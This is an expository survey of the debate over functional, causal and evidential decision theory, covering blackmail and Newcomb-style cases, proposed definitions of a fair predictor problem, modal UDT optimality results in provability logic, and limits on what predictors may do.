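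David Gauthier had already defended a similar view, that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in the agent's interest to have. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attacks this view with a story about two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. The first keeps threatening to explode a bomb to enslave the second, who sensibly becomes the kind of person who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the first then threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for the second person to refuse, even though they will both die.

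Gauthier revised his view so that the agent must still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that the disposition had once saved the agent's life, so under the revised view it is still rational to die over a coconut. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be useful at the time of acting. But that would undermine his attempt to show that keeping promises is rational, because being trustworthy is often useful when people make an agreement and disadvantageous when they have to honour it.

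Gauthier also argued that accepting his view would be good for us. Parfit replied that a belief can be useful and false, and cited an objection by Shelly Kagan. Gauthier started from the standard theory of self-interest, on which people should adopt his view because doing so benefits them. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, since the two conflict. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe.

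The dispute over FDT is largely about the same thing. Suppose a blackmailer predicts people's responses with 99 percent accuracy and writes only to those he expects to pay. He demands $100, and exposure would cost the victim $5,000. Someone who would pay receives a letter 99 times in 100 and loses $99 on average. Someone who would refuse receives one once in 100 times and loses $50 on average. It is better to be a refuser, but anyone holding a letter loses less by paying.

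In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that the person who has received the blackmail letter should pay. That person can no longer avoid being blackmailed, so how the blackmail came about is irrelevant. He accepts that an engineer might want to build an agent that refuses. But the engineer could do this by building a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer exposure to giving in, which would not require a new theory of rationality.

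Schwarz also doubts that FDT's followers always do better. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children, and FDT's followers in this situation have worse lives than CDT's.

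MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100, and taking Left is free. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put a bomb in Left. Nobody will ever predict the agent's choices again. FDT recommends taking Left, even though the agent will burn to death.

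A supporter of updateless decision theory replied to MacAskill that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. We can then score each policy over everything that might have happened. If the simulated agent reads the same note, a policy of taking Right costs $100 every time, while a policy of taking Left is free but carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death. Left therefore has the better expected result unless burning is worse than losing $10²⁶. On this view, the agent who burns has followed a good policy and been extraordinarily unlucky.

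MacAskill objected that judging choices by earlier probabilities gives absurd results. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tried both and prefers hummus, would still have to choose avocado. The reply was that a policy can depend on what the agent learns, and "take whichever you turn out to like" has a higher expected value than "take avocado", even by the earlier probabilities. The two sides still disagree about Bomb, where the best policy requires an act that the agent knows will be disastrous.

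MacAskill thinks that causal decision theorists can keep what is attractive in FDT by assessing acts, characters and rules separately, each by its expected effects. It might then be best to be someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, even though defecting is the right act. He compares this to chess, where checkmate decides who wins but players do better by following rules of thumb. He adds that the best procedure for a real agent would also be a collection of rules of thumb, and would depend on what its world is like.

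The argument resumed in June 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blog essay that defends the distinction between useful dispositions and rational acts. In one case, a predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those he expects to cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. The disposition to do this is useful, but a person who has already been awake for thirty years gains nothing by cutting off the leg. The essay also argues that "FDT gets the most utility" begs the question, because the dispute is about which utility matters. CDT gets the most of the utility that an act causes, and EDT gets the most of the utility that an act is evidence for.

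Defenders of FDT can answer that the separation has a drawback. Everyone agrees that the blackmailer's victim should have committed to refusing, given the chance. People who can resolve now to act as they would have wished to commit themselves, and can keep that resolution, will receive fewer letters. If a theory implies that they should make the resolution but would be irrational to keep it, its advice can seem self-defeating. Parfit would accept that implication, since he thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally.

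In the comments on his report, Schwarz granted that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He preferred to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about, and CDT agents generally do better by that test. He added that he couldn't prove his test was the better one. Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority only in "fair" problems, and MacAskill considers this a weak claim until somebody defines "fair" problems and explains why they are interesting.

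## What makes a predictor's test fair?

MacAskill's complaint was partly that "fair" has no precise definition. Yudkowsky and Soares offer an informal one, under which a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. The payoffs may therefore depend on what the agent does or would do, but not on why. This distinguishes Newcomb's predictor from one that penalises agents for following a particular theory. But the definition doesn't exclude every problem that targets a theory, and nobody has found a fix that everyone accepts.

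### Payoffs for acts and payoffs for reasons

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option. This is a terrible rule in most problems, but a predictor could reward agents who follow it and punish everyone else.

Suppose an agent always picks the option that comes first alphabetically, and the options are "accept" and "decline". If the predictor pays $10 to anyone who accepts, the problem is fair because the payment depends only on the choice. The alphabetical agent does well, but so does an agent that accepts because it wants $10. If the predictor instead pays only those who accept *because* the word comes first, the problem is unfair, since two agents can make the same choice and get different amounts. The alphabetical agent's winnings are then no evidence that its rule is good.

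*Problematic Problems for TDT* describes another clearly unfair case, called Discrimination. Omega sets out Newcomb's two boxes, but leaves the closed one empty if it detects that the agent is running TDT, and otherwise puts $1,000,000 in it. The agent's choice doesn't affect what Omega does, so everyone should take both boxes. The TDT agent then gets $1,000 and everyone else gets $1,001,000.

The other parts of the definition are needed too. An agent with false beliefs about the boxes can choose sensibly and still lose. A mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem is rewarding behaviour in a different problem from the one the agent faces. But "behaviour" has to include what the agent would do in circumstances that never arise. If a blackmailer foresees that someone would refuse to pay, he doesn't write to them, so they benefit from how they would have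 responded.

By this standard, Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem isn't quite fair. Because it includes a penalty for choosing at random, someone who takes one box on a coin toss ends up worse off than someone who takes one box after reflection.

Whether a problem is fair depends on the rule that sets the payoffs, and we can't always infer that rule from the payoffs agents have received. Yudkowsky illustrated this with two vaccines. Everybody who chose vaccine A was ill for a week, and everybody who chose B was ill for a month, so the length of the illness seems to depend only on the choice. But people with one of two genotypes would be ill for just a day if they took B, and by coincidence none of them has ever taken it. The effect of choosing B therefore depends on genotype as well as the choice, although this doesn't appear in the records. Conversely, a predictor that errs one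 time in ten will give different payoffs to agents who chose alike, but the problem is still fair if the chance of error is the same for all of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory outperforms all others in every setting. They claim that FDT seems to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, and say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it does worse than a rival. They add that a general claim of this kind depends on formalising fairness.

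### Fair problems that one theory loses

"Functional Decision Theory" describes, in a footnote, a game that makes fairness hard to define. Someone has a copy of Fiona, an agent that follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows causal decision theory, might win. The game seems unfair to Fiona, even though the punishment depends only on what the player does, since Carl would also lose if he acted as the copy did.

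The problems that target a theory work the same way. In DP(XDT), the person filling the boxes consults XDT and never examines the agent. Skalse points out that this distinguishes DP(XDT) from a problem that directly punishes people for following a theory. *Problematic Problems for TDT* similarly argues that its own problems are at least as fair as Newcomb's, because the reward doesn't depend on the method the agent uses to choose or on its choices in other problems.

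Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result in the game "act differently from Fiona" with Carl's result in "act differently from Carl", rather than comparing both agents in Fiona's game.

This idea works quite well for Skalse's problem. Each theory now faces the version that targets it, in which its followers can get at most $1,000. An FDT agent gets the full $1,000 because it knows that whoever filled the boxes worked out FDT's verdict, so it compares getting $1,000 from the transparent box with getting nothing from the opaque one.

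But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to translate every unfair problem into an equivalent one for another theory, and translation doesn't always help. In drnickbone's variant where a coin toss decides whether Omega simulates TDT or CDT, swapping the two theories leaves the problem unchanged, so the TDT agent still averages $1,000 less than the CDT agent.

One commenter thought this shortfall didn't matter, and suggested treating the problem as a game between the two theories:

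| | The other theory recommends one box | The other theory recommends both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| This theory recommends one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| This theory recommends both boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

A theory's followers earn far more if it recommends taking one box, whatever the other theory recommends. CDT's followers earn more than TDT's only because TDT's recommendation causes the box to be filled for them half the time. CDT's followers would earn much more still if CDT also recommended one box. So even when a problem treats two theories symmetrically, the one whose followers earn more may be giving worse advice.

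### Leaving theories out of the rules

A simpler fix is to require that the rules of a fair problem not mention any decision theory. Another commenter on the TDT problems suggested a version of this: a problem is fair if Omega simulates whichever agent faces it, and unfair if Omega simulates a particular theory. Newcomb's predictor would pass this test, but drnickbone's Omega would not.

The commenter also saw how to get around the rule. Omega could run a computation that always gives the same answers as TDT, without anything in its memory that says "TDT". We could try to ban equivalent computations as well, but no general method can determine whether two programs always give the same answers. (If one could, we could use it to solve the halting problem.)

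The requirement would also exclude problems that seem worth including. In one bargaining game, a player faces a rock with "$9" painted on it, gives in and takes $1. Somebody defended that player's theory by saying that the game is unfair, so the rock's success doesn't count. The player gives in to a rock but wouldn't give in to an agent that demanded $9 after careful calculation, so the player is responding to how the demand came about. The reply was that this makes the *player* unfair. If we can't count games against agents who respond to our reasoning, we can't count many ordinary negotiations, and it isn't very impressive for a theory to come first once we have excluded its own followers as opponents.

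The requirement also counts the spiteful game as fair. In this game, the predictor puts the million in whichever box the agent won't take. The rules don't refer to any theory, and agents who behave alike get the same result, which is nothing if the predictor can foresee their choices. So a problem can be fair even if no predictable agent can win it.

### Starting with the same information

In drnickbone's first problem, a CDT agent can infer from Omega's announcement that it isn't the simulated TDT agent. A TDT agent can't tell whether it is the simulated one, because the simulated agent heard the same announcement. The TDT agent lacks this information because it runs TDT, regardless of what it decides.

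Someone on LessWrong therefore proposed that in a fair problem, an agent's initial information shouldn't depend on its source code. Once we fix the agent's decisions, neither what it learns along the way nor its final result should depend on its source code. The TDT problem fails the first condition.

Skalse develops a similar response by asking when two agents are facing the *same* problem, and distinguishes three kinds of equivalence:

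- Two situations are *physically equivalent* if they have the same possible states and actions, the actions have the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same value.
- They are *experientially equivalent* if the agents make identical observations before they choose.
- They are *epistemically equivalent* if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

Physically equivalent situations are usually experientially equivalent, and experientially equivalent situations are usually epistemically equivalent. DP(XDT) is an exception. A follower of XDT and a follower of YDT see the same boxes under the same rule, and the boxes hold the same amounts for both. But if they know which theory they follow, they draw different conclusions from their own choices. Taking the opaque box would give the XDT follower evidence that XDT permits it and that the box is therefore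 empty, but it would give the YDT follower no such evidence. If two agents must have the same beliefs to face the same problem, these two face different problems, and DP(XDT) doesn't show that YDT outperforms XDT.

But the same standard rules out comparing EDT's winnings with CDT's in Newcomb's problem if the agents can work out what they will do. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, before choosing, the EDT agent is 99 percent sure that the closed box is full, and the CDT agent is 99 percent sure that it is empty.

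| | Skalse's problem, followers of XDT and YDT | Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT and CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Physically equivalent | Yes | Yes, from the moment of choice |
| Experientially equivalent | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemically equivalent if they can predict their own choices | No | No |
| Epistemically equivalent if they can't | Possibly | Possibly |

Newcomb's problem counts as physically equivalent here because the box could be full or empty for either agent, and each choice has the same consequences in each case. None of the three standards excludes Skalse's problem while allowing Newcomb's. The epistemic standard also makes the comparison depend on how well the agents know themselves. Two agents who had no idea what they were about to do could be in the same problem, but would be in different problems after thinking a little longer. Skalse notes that some people may find this undesirable.

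### Fairness in provability logic

One objection to drnickbone's problems was that they might not be well defined, because Omega has to simulate an agent facing a problem that includes the result of that simulation. Benja Fallenstein, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered this objection by stating a problem of this kind in provability logic, a logic for reasoning about which mathematical statements are provable. *A primer on provability logic* gives the background.

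Agents and worlds are both programs in this framework. Newcomb's problem becomes a world that runs the agent's program twice, once to decide whether to fill the closed box and once to see what the agent takes. The agent can't run the world in return, because then neither program would finish. It can only look for proofs about the world, such as a proof that taking one box brings $1,000,000. A theorem about self-referential statements guarantees that every decision theory of this type gives exactly one answer to every such problem.

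Fallenstein's fairness condition is that if agents A and B take the same act, they get the same outcome. Writing P(A) for the outcome that agent A gets in problem P, the condition is

(A ↔ B) → (P(A) ↔ P(B)),

and the logic has to be able to prove it. Fallenstein calls a problem that meets this condition *provably extensional*. Such a problem amounts to a list with one outcome for each act. Newcomb's problem qualifies when the predictor runs the agent, because one-boxing then pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, whatever program the agent uses.

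A problem can target a theory even if each action leads to the same outcome for every agent. Fallenstein calls such problems "evil". An evil problem for a theory T gives the second-best outcome to any agent that does what T does in that same problem, and the best outcome to any agent that does something else. Agents that follow T can therefore never get the best outcome.

Modal UDT is a version of updateless decision theory that Vladimir Slepnev designed for this framework. It works through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the available acts in order and looks for a proof that taking the act would lead to that outcome. It takes the first act for which it finds a proof. If it never finds one, it takes act 1.

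In its own evil problem with two acts, modal UDT first looks for a proof that one of them brings the best outcome. If it found one, it would take that act and get the best outcome, which is impossible because that outcome requires acting differently from modal UDT. So it finds none. It then looks for a proof that act 1 brings the second-best outcome and finds one, because it can prove that it will match itself. It therefore takes act 1, and a program that does nothing but take act 2 gets the best outcome.

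### When a proof-searching agent does as well as possible

Modal UDT fails here because it can't prove what is on the list. Its basic axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose we add two true axioms, that act 1 brings the second-best outcome in this problem and that act 2 brings the best. The new agent then finds a proof that act 2 brings the best outcome, so it takes act 2 and gets that outcome.

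Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, some finite set of true axioms lets modal UDT get the best outcome that any agent could get on that problem.

The theorem gives each problem its own set of axioms. No single set can work for every problem, because an agent with the added axioms has an evil problem of its own. The axioms serve the same purpose as the exception that turned XDT into XDT+, but they are facts about the problem, and the agent works out for itself what to do with them.

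*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens the theorem. It shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory in the framework on any fair problem, provided modal UDT's axioms let it prove what the rival would do and what the rival would get. This is because modal UDT starts with the best outcomes, so it either stops at something at least as good as the rival's result or reaches the rival's action and copies it.

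According to a comment there, Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found a further simplification. The agent needs only a strong enough assumption that arithmetic is consistent, rather than special axioms for each problem. The weakest such assumption is that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove a contradiction. A stronger one is that it doesn't prove that it proves a contradiction, and we can continue like this for as many steps as we like. For every problem in the class, some number of steps is enough. A problem that targets modal UDT at one level therefore can't stop a version at a high enough level from getting the best outcome.

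One commenter took the evil problems less seriously for a similar reason. To beat UDT, the rival has to work out UDT's answer first, so it has to think for longer than UDT does. If one agent has eleven years to think and another has ten, it isn't surprising that the first can solve a problem the second can't. The UDT agent could do equally well if we told it what its rival had decided. On this view, the rival wins because it knows more, and a theory isn't worse because its followers lack a fact they couldn't have computed in time.

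That seems right about any one evil problem. But it doesn't give us a theory that wins on all fair problems, since some problem still targets an agent with eleven years.

### Where the theorem stops

Modal UDT can't be implemented because it has to know when no proof exists, and a search through infinitely many proofs can't establish that. The agent would need an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares proved a related result for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length, though they hadn't published it when Fallenstein wrote. A contributor to this line of work later said he had defined three equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, but hadn't managed to define one for ordinary programs.

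The theorem also applies only to predictors that *run* the agent. The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire showed that it fails for predictors that try to prove what the agent will do. For example, an agent might face two worlds in which it can go left or right. It wins in World 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that it goes left, and in World 2 if Peano arithmetic proves that it goes right. An agent that always goes left wins in World 1 and one that always goes right wins in World 2, but no agent in Fallenstein's framework can win in both.

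The proof is short:

1. An agent of this type chooses by checking which statements about its world are provable.
2. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement. Every check would succeed in both worlds, so the agent would go the same way in both. Peano arithmetic can itself prove this.
3. Suppose Peano arithmetic also proves that the agent goes left in World 1 and right in World 2. It then proves that the agent goes different ways, and so it can conclude that it is consistent.
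4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove that it is consistent unless it is inconsistent. So the predictor can't have both proofs, and at least one world doesn't pay.

These worlds aren't provably extensional. In World 1, an agent that goes left gets paid if the predictor can prove that it goes left, and gets nothing otherwise. The worlds are therefore unfair by Fallenstein's condition. Intuitively, though, neither World 1 nor Agent Simulates Predictor is biased against any way of thinking, because their predictors are just limited in ability.

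The impossibility depends on how limited the predictor is. The predictor in a discussion attached to *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* uses a much stronger system, PA+100. Because PA+100 can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, step 4 no longer produces a contradiction, and a commenter noticed that some agent can then win in both worlds. But even this predictor can't always predict modal UDT, and a variant called escalating modal UDT still does worse than an agent that always takes the same act.

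### Whether Newcomb's problem is unfair to CDT

The oldest complaint is that Newcomb's problem is unfair because its predictor punishes people for being rational, and causal decision theorists can't help reasoning as they do.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that agents may have no say in which decision procedure they run, but they distinguish this from the claim that agents have no say in what they do. The predictor decides whether to fill the box by forecasting whether Carl will take one box, not by checking his brain for CDT. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reason, even if they pick the option that comes first alphabetically.

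They also think it begs the question to dismiss a new theory's success by saying that a problem rewards irrationality, because the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational. By contrast, we already know that the alphabetical rule is bad because it gives bad answers nearly everywhere else.

But a causal decision theorist can still give Lewis's reply, that no million was available to Carl when he chose. This reply depends on what we hold fixed when we ask what an agent would have got by acting differently. Fallenstein distinguished between asking how a different agent would have done in this agent's place and asking how this agent would have done if its program had given a different answer. A causal decision theorist uses a third comparison, in which only the act changes and the contents of the boxes stay the same.

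Suppose that XDT permits only the transparent box, and that Newcomb's predictor is perfect. The last two comparisons then give opposite verdicts:

| What we change | Newcomb's problem | Skalse's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only the act, with the boxes as they are | Taking both pays one-boxers $1,001,000 and two-boxers $1,000, so the problem is unfair | The opaque box pays everyone $2,000, so the problem is fair |
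| The procedure's answer, wherever anyone computes it | One box pays everyone $1,000,000 and both pay $1,000, so the problem is fair | The opaque box pays XDT's followers nothing and YDT's $2,000, so the problem is unfair |

The second row gives defenders of FDT the principle they were looking for, which counts Newcomb's problem as fair and excludes the problem that targets XDT. But the principle isn't neutral, because it relies on FDT's way of working out what would happen. Someone who accepts CDT will prefer the first row, under which Newcomb's problem is unfair and DP(CDT) is a fair problem that CDT's followers can lose.

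It is also hard to say precisely what would happen if a program gave an answer that it doesn't give. Fallenstein found a case in which modal UDT gets this wrong. Act 2 always brings a middling outcome. Act 1 brings the best outcome, unless it is provable that the agent won't take act 1, in which case it brings the worst. Any agent that actually takes act 1 gets the best outcome, because nobody can correctly prove that it won't. But modal UDT, using Peano arithmetic alone, can prove that if it takes act 1, it gets the worst outcome, so it takes act 2. The conditional it proves is true, because the agent never takes act 1 and a conditional with a false first part is true, but it is a bad guide to what taking act 1 would have brought.

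Agreement about fairness wouldn't end the dispute about CDT. Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Nearly all the people who take just one box leave with $1 million, and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. The payoffs depend only on what people do or would do, so the problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. Schwarz still thinks it is rational to take both boxes, because doing so guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. He objects to judging whether a choice is rational by how well the people who make it fare, even when the test is fair.

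Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, doubts that defining a class of fair problems is very useful. He said so in a discussion of whether the Agent Simulates Predictor problem is fair. Some participants thought it wasn't, because the predictor can follow only some agents' reasoning. Another suggested it would be fair if the agent and predictor met many times, since a predictor that learned from experience would eventually infer the agent's policy, whatever the agent's source code.

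Dai asked why anyone would want to exclude the problem, since it didn't look impossible to him. If one theory handles problems of this kind well and another handles the rest, a third could have the agent identify which kind it faces and apply the right theory. He could see that defining a class of problems might help in stating technical results about a theory, but the only other motive he could think of was to justify leaving some problems unsolved. He thought it better to look for the theory with the best trade-offs across the problems agents can expect to face.

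The reply was that theorists have learned a lot from defining such classes of problems. One class led to CDT, whose followers do as well as anyone when payoffs depend only on acts already performed and the agent knows each act's payoff. A wider class, in which payoffs can also depend on what the agent would do, led to TDT. Like any other theory, Dai's combined theory would have a problem that targets it, but Agent Simulates Predictor isn't that problem, so the existence of such a problem is no reason to expect the combined theory to fail on Agent Simulates Predictor.

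## Should the predictor be limited to enforcing rules stated in advance?

Definitions of fairness restrict what an agent's payoff may depend on. We could instead restrict the predictor, allowing only rule-enforcing predictors and not hostile ones. We might require the predictor to fix its rule before it examines anyone, and to tell the truth about that rule to the agent and every simulation of the agent.

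### Fixing the rule first

Suppose a predictor reads each agent's program to find out which theory the agent follows, then sets up the version of Skalse's two boxes that targets that theory. No agent gets more than $1,000. If the predictor has to choose its target before it meets any agents, those that follow other theories may do better. We can also compare all the agents' scores, because they played the same game.

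A predictor that fixes its rule in advance can still be hostile. In the spiteful game, the predictor puts the million in whichever box the agent won't take, and it could announce this a year ahead. It could even announce that it will find out which theory each agent follows and target that theory. Ruling this out would also require restricting payoffs that depend on the agent's theory, a restriction that is hard to define.

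So a fixed rule gives every agent the same test, but that test may still be harsh. The rule also excludes opponents who adapt to their targets, such as a blackmailer who checks a victim's bank balance before deciding what to demand.

### Telling the truth about the rule

On one view, "Omega" is shorthand for a problem with no complications beyond those in its description, so an agent who suspects that Omega is a conjuror is facing a different problem. On this view, we should work out what to do with an honest predictor before we add the possibility of fraud, just as physics students learn about frictionless pulleys before real ones.

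A critic of this view replied that a good agent shouldn't be so trusting, because stage magicians also do apparently impossible things. A thousand correct forecasts might be better evidence of a trick than of a being that can foresee every human choice. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a 2026 forum post, partly agrees that someone who really met one of Omega's stranger problems should rethink their assumptions and wonder if they had gone crazy. But it says that in a hypothetical case, we have already fixed what the agent believes.

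A discussion below *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 essay defending FDT, gives a good reason to require predictors to be honest. If they may lie freely, any theory can win. The essay's author imagines a game in which everyone is told that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the truth is the reverse. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend A, so their followers get nothing. Followers of "Bad Decision Theory", which does the opposite of whatever CDT recommends, get $10.

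The restriction has to cover simulations too, because their answers determine the payoffs. The essay requires the agent to know everything about the situation in advance, including which simulations of the agent the predictor might run, but not whether it is itself a simulation. If the agent could tell, it could take one box in the simulation and both in reality, and collect $1,001,000.

Sharing this much information may also remove the disagreement that Newcomb's problem is supposed to produce. One commenter argued, much as Neal does, that a CDT agent that might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, so CDT and FDT should nearly always agree under the essay's assumptions. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* rejects this reasoning, arguing that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case a conscious agent knows it is the real one,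 and that a selfish simulation wouldn't care how much money the real agent got.

### Rules that no predictor can enforce

An honest predictor can announce a rule it can't follow. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the large box holds the million. Omega's rule is to fill the large box if and only if the agent will take that box alone.

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) consider an agent that takes only the large box when that box is empty, and otherwise takes both boxes. If Omega fills the large box, the agent takes both, so Omega should have left it empty. If Omega leaves it empty, the agent takes only that box, so Omega should have filled it. Omega can't avoid this however intelligent it is. The agent only has to look in the box, whereas Scriven's avoider needed enough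 computing power to duplicate the forecast.

Assuming that Omega is right only 99 percent of the time doesn't remove the contradiction either, because this agent makes every forecast wrong.

The rule has the opposite defect for an agent that takes one box only when the large box is *full*. The agent takes one box if Omega fills the large box and both if Omega leaves it empty, so Omega's forecast is right either way. The rule therefore doesn't determine whether this agent gets $1,000,000 or $1,000.

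Christopher Meacham avoids the contradiction by banning agents from following policies that would falsify the prediction. But "look in the box and do the opposite" is one of the easiest procedures to implement, and banning it doesn't change the rule. The ban also doesn't settle what happens to the agent that takes one box only when the large box is full.

### Predicting the response to an input

MacDermott and colleagues prefer a repair that Drescher and others have used, which changes what Omega predicts. Omega fills the large box if and only if the agent would take one box *on seeing it full*. Whether the agent would do so has a definite answer for every agent with a fixed policy. The agent that does the opposite would take both boxes on seeing the large one full, so Omega leaves it empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. This is consistent with Omega's rule, because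 Omega predicted only what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

Omega could equally well predict the response to an empty box. With perfect predictions, the two versions give quite different results:

| Agent's policy | Contents consistent with the original rule | Payoff if Omega predicts the response to a full box | Payoff if Omega predicts the response to an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
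| Always take both | Empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one only if the large box is full | Full or empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one only if the large box is empty | Neither | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The policy in the last row goes from worst to best. A rule-enforcing predictor must therefore announce which input it will test as well as what it will pay.

MacDermott and colleagues propose a general principle that a forecast should depend on the agent's decision rule, meaning how it would respond to each observation, not on the decision itself. They draw problems as graphs, with arrows from each thing to whatever depends on it. Under the original rule, the forecast depends on the decision, and the decision depends on the forecast the agent sees in the box, so the arrows form a loop. Making the forecast depend on the decision rule instead removes the loop.

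The repaired problem is a usable test. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about how an agent responds to a full box, an agent that always takes both boxes averages $11,000. An agent that takes one box when it sees the million, and both otherwise, averages $990,010. Agents that follow CDT or EDT always take both boxes, although they would gladly have bound themselves to the second policy.

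*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a LessWrong post, describes a related difficulty in Parfit's Hitchhiker, where a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to town only if he predicts that they will pay him once there. If the driver is never wrong, he never takes a non-payer to town. It is then unclear what he is predicting about a non-payer, because a non-payer in town is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction.

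One could let the driver make occasional mistakes. Suppose he draws a number from 1 to 10,000, gives anyone a lift if the number is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. A non-payer could then end up in town, so it makes sense to ask what they would do there. But as the post points out, people may want to act differently when they know the driver can be wrong, so allowing mistakes may change the problem.

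The post's own solution is to treat the agent as something that turns observations into actions. An implementable procedure can take "I was in the desert and now I am in town" as an input and return an answer, even if the agent could never truthfully receive that input. The post concludes that it is meaningful to ask what an agent would do given an impossible input, though not what it would do in an impossible situation. Updateless decision theory already does something very similar.

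In a dialogue published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), an anonymous critic suspected that many problems with perfect predictors are internally inconsistent. The original rule for transparent boxes is inconsistent, but specifying the input fixes this.

However, the repair makes complete honesty impossible. An agent that always takes both boxes will never see a full one, so to find out how it would respond, Omega has to show a full box to a simulation of it. The simulation can know the rule and know that it may be a simulation, but Omega can't also promise that the real agent will find what the simulation sees. So we can require Omega to be honest about the rule and about which simulations exist, but not about every observation.

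### Newcomb's Revenge

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case that tests both restrictions. Some people think we should all make ourselves into one-boxers now, in case we ever meet Newcomb's predictor. Schwarz agrees that one-boxers would probably do better in Newcomb's problem, but asks why the difference should show up only there.

In his example, Newcomb's Revenge, an agent again faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque one, and can take the opaque box or both. A demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in *Newcomb's problem*. The demon has left the opaque box empty if the agent would one-box there, and put $1,000,000 in it if the agent would two-box.

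Nothing the agent does in Revenge affects the demon's forecast about Newcomb's problem, so everyone takes both boxes. Schwarz confirmed this to a commenter who thought FDT could escape by taking both boxes there. Agents who would one-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, and those who would two-box get $1,001,000.

We can work out how common Newcomb's problem has to be for the one-boxing disposition to pay. Suppose an agent meets only these two problems, a fraction f of them are Newcomb's problem, and all predictions are perfect. The average payoffs are then

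one-boxing disposition: 1,000,000f + 1,000(1 − f)

two-boxing disposition: 1,000f + 1,001,000(1 − f).

The first is larger when 999,000f > 1,000,000(1 − f), or f > 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, which is about 0.50025. So Newcomb's problem has to come up just over half the time. The accuracy of the predictions hardly affects this threshold, which rises to about 0.501 if both predictors are right only 60 percent of the time.

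Schwarz considers the two problems equally far-fetched, and says we can't tell which disposition is better without more information about the world. One reader replied that people meet problems like Newcomb's all the time, whereas demons who punish us for being trustworthy are rare. Employers and friends decide how far to trust us by judging our character, so trustworthy people give up small gains from cheating but win a large reward. Schwarz answered that real people care about more than money or years in prison, including integrity, their reputation and the other person's welfare. He wondered how much of the case for FDT depends on leaving these out.

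Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition because it pays agents for their behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz doesn't see why it is any more unfair than Newcomb's Problem, since the predictor there favours people disposed to one-box, just as the demon in Revenge favours people disposed to two-box.

Revenge meets the first restriction, since the demon can fix her rule before she meets anyone. Without this restriction, a hostile predictor could examine each agent before choosing the game. It would offer Revenge to everyone who would one-box in Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's problem to everyone else, so every agent would get $1,000. If the predictor has to choose one game for everybody, one of the two dispositions earns about a thousand times as much as the other.

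### Whether the simulation has been deceived

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* uses a similar case to argue that Newcomb's problem is as unfair to two-boxers as Revenge is to one-boxers. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that Revenge breaks the second restriction. The real agent knows it is facing Revenge, but the demon has told the simulated agent it is facing Newcomb's problem.

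Suppose the simulation knows that it may be part of Revenge. An FDT agent then considers what it should do in the simulation and in reality:

| | Real agent takes one box | Real agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agent takes one box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Simulated agent takes both | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

It takes both boxes each time and gets $1,001,000, as a CDT agent does. FDT agents do badly only if the simulation is sure it is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

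A commenter wondered how the simulated agent could know to give a different answer. If it hears the usual description of Newcomb's problem, it can't answer differently depending on whether the real agent faces Newcomb's problem or Revenge. If it has enough information to distinguish the two cases, it can probably tell that it is a simulation.

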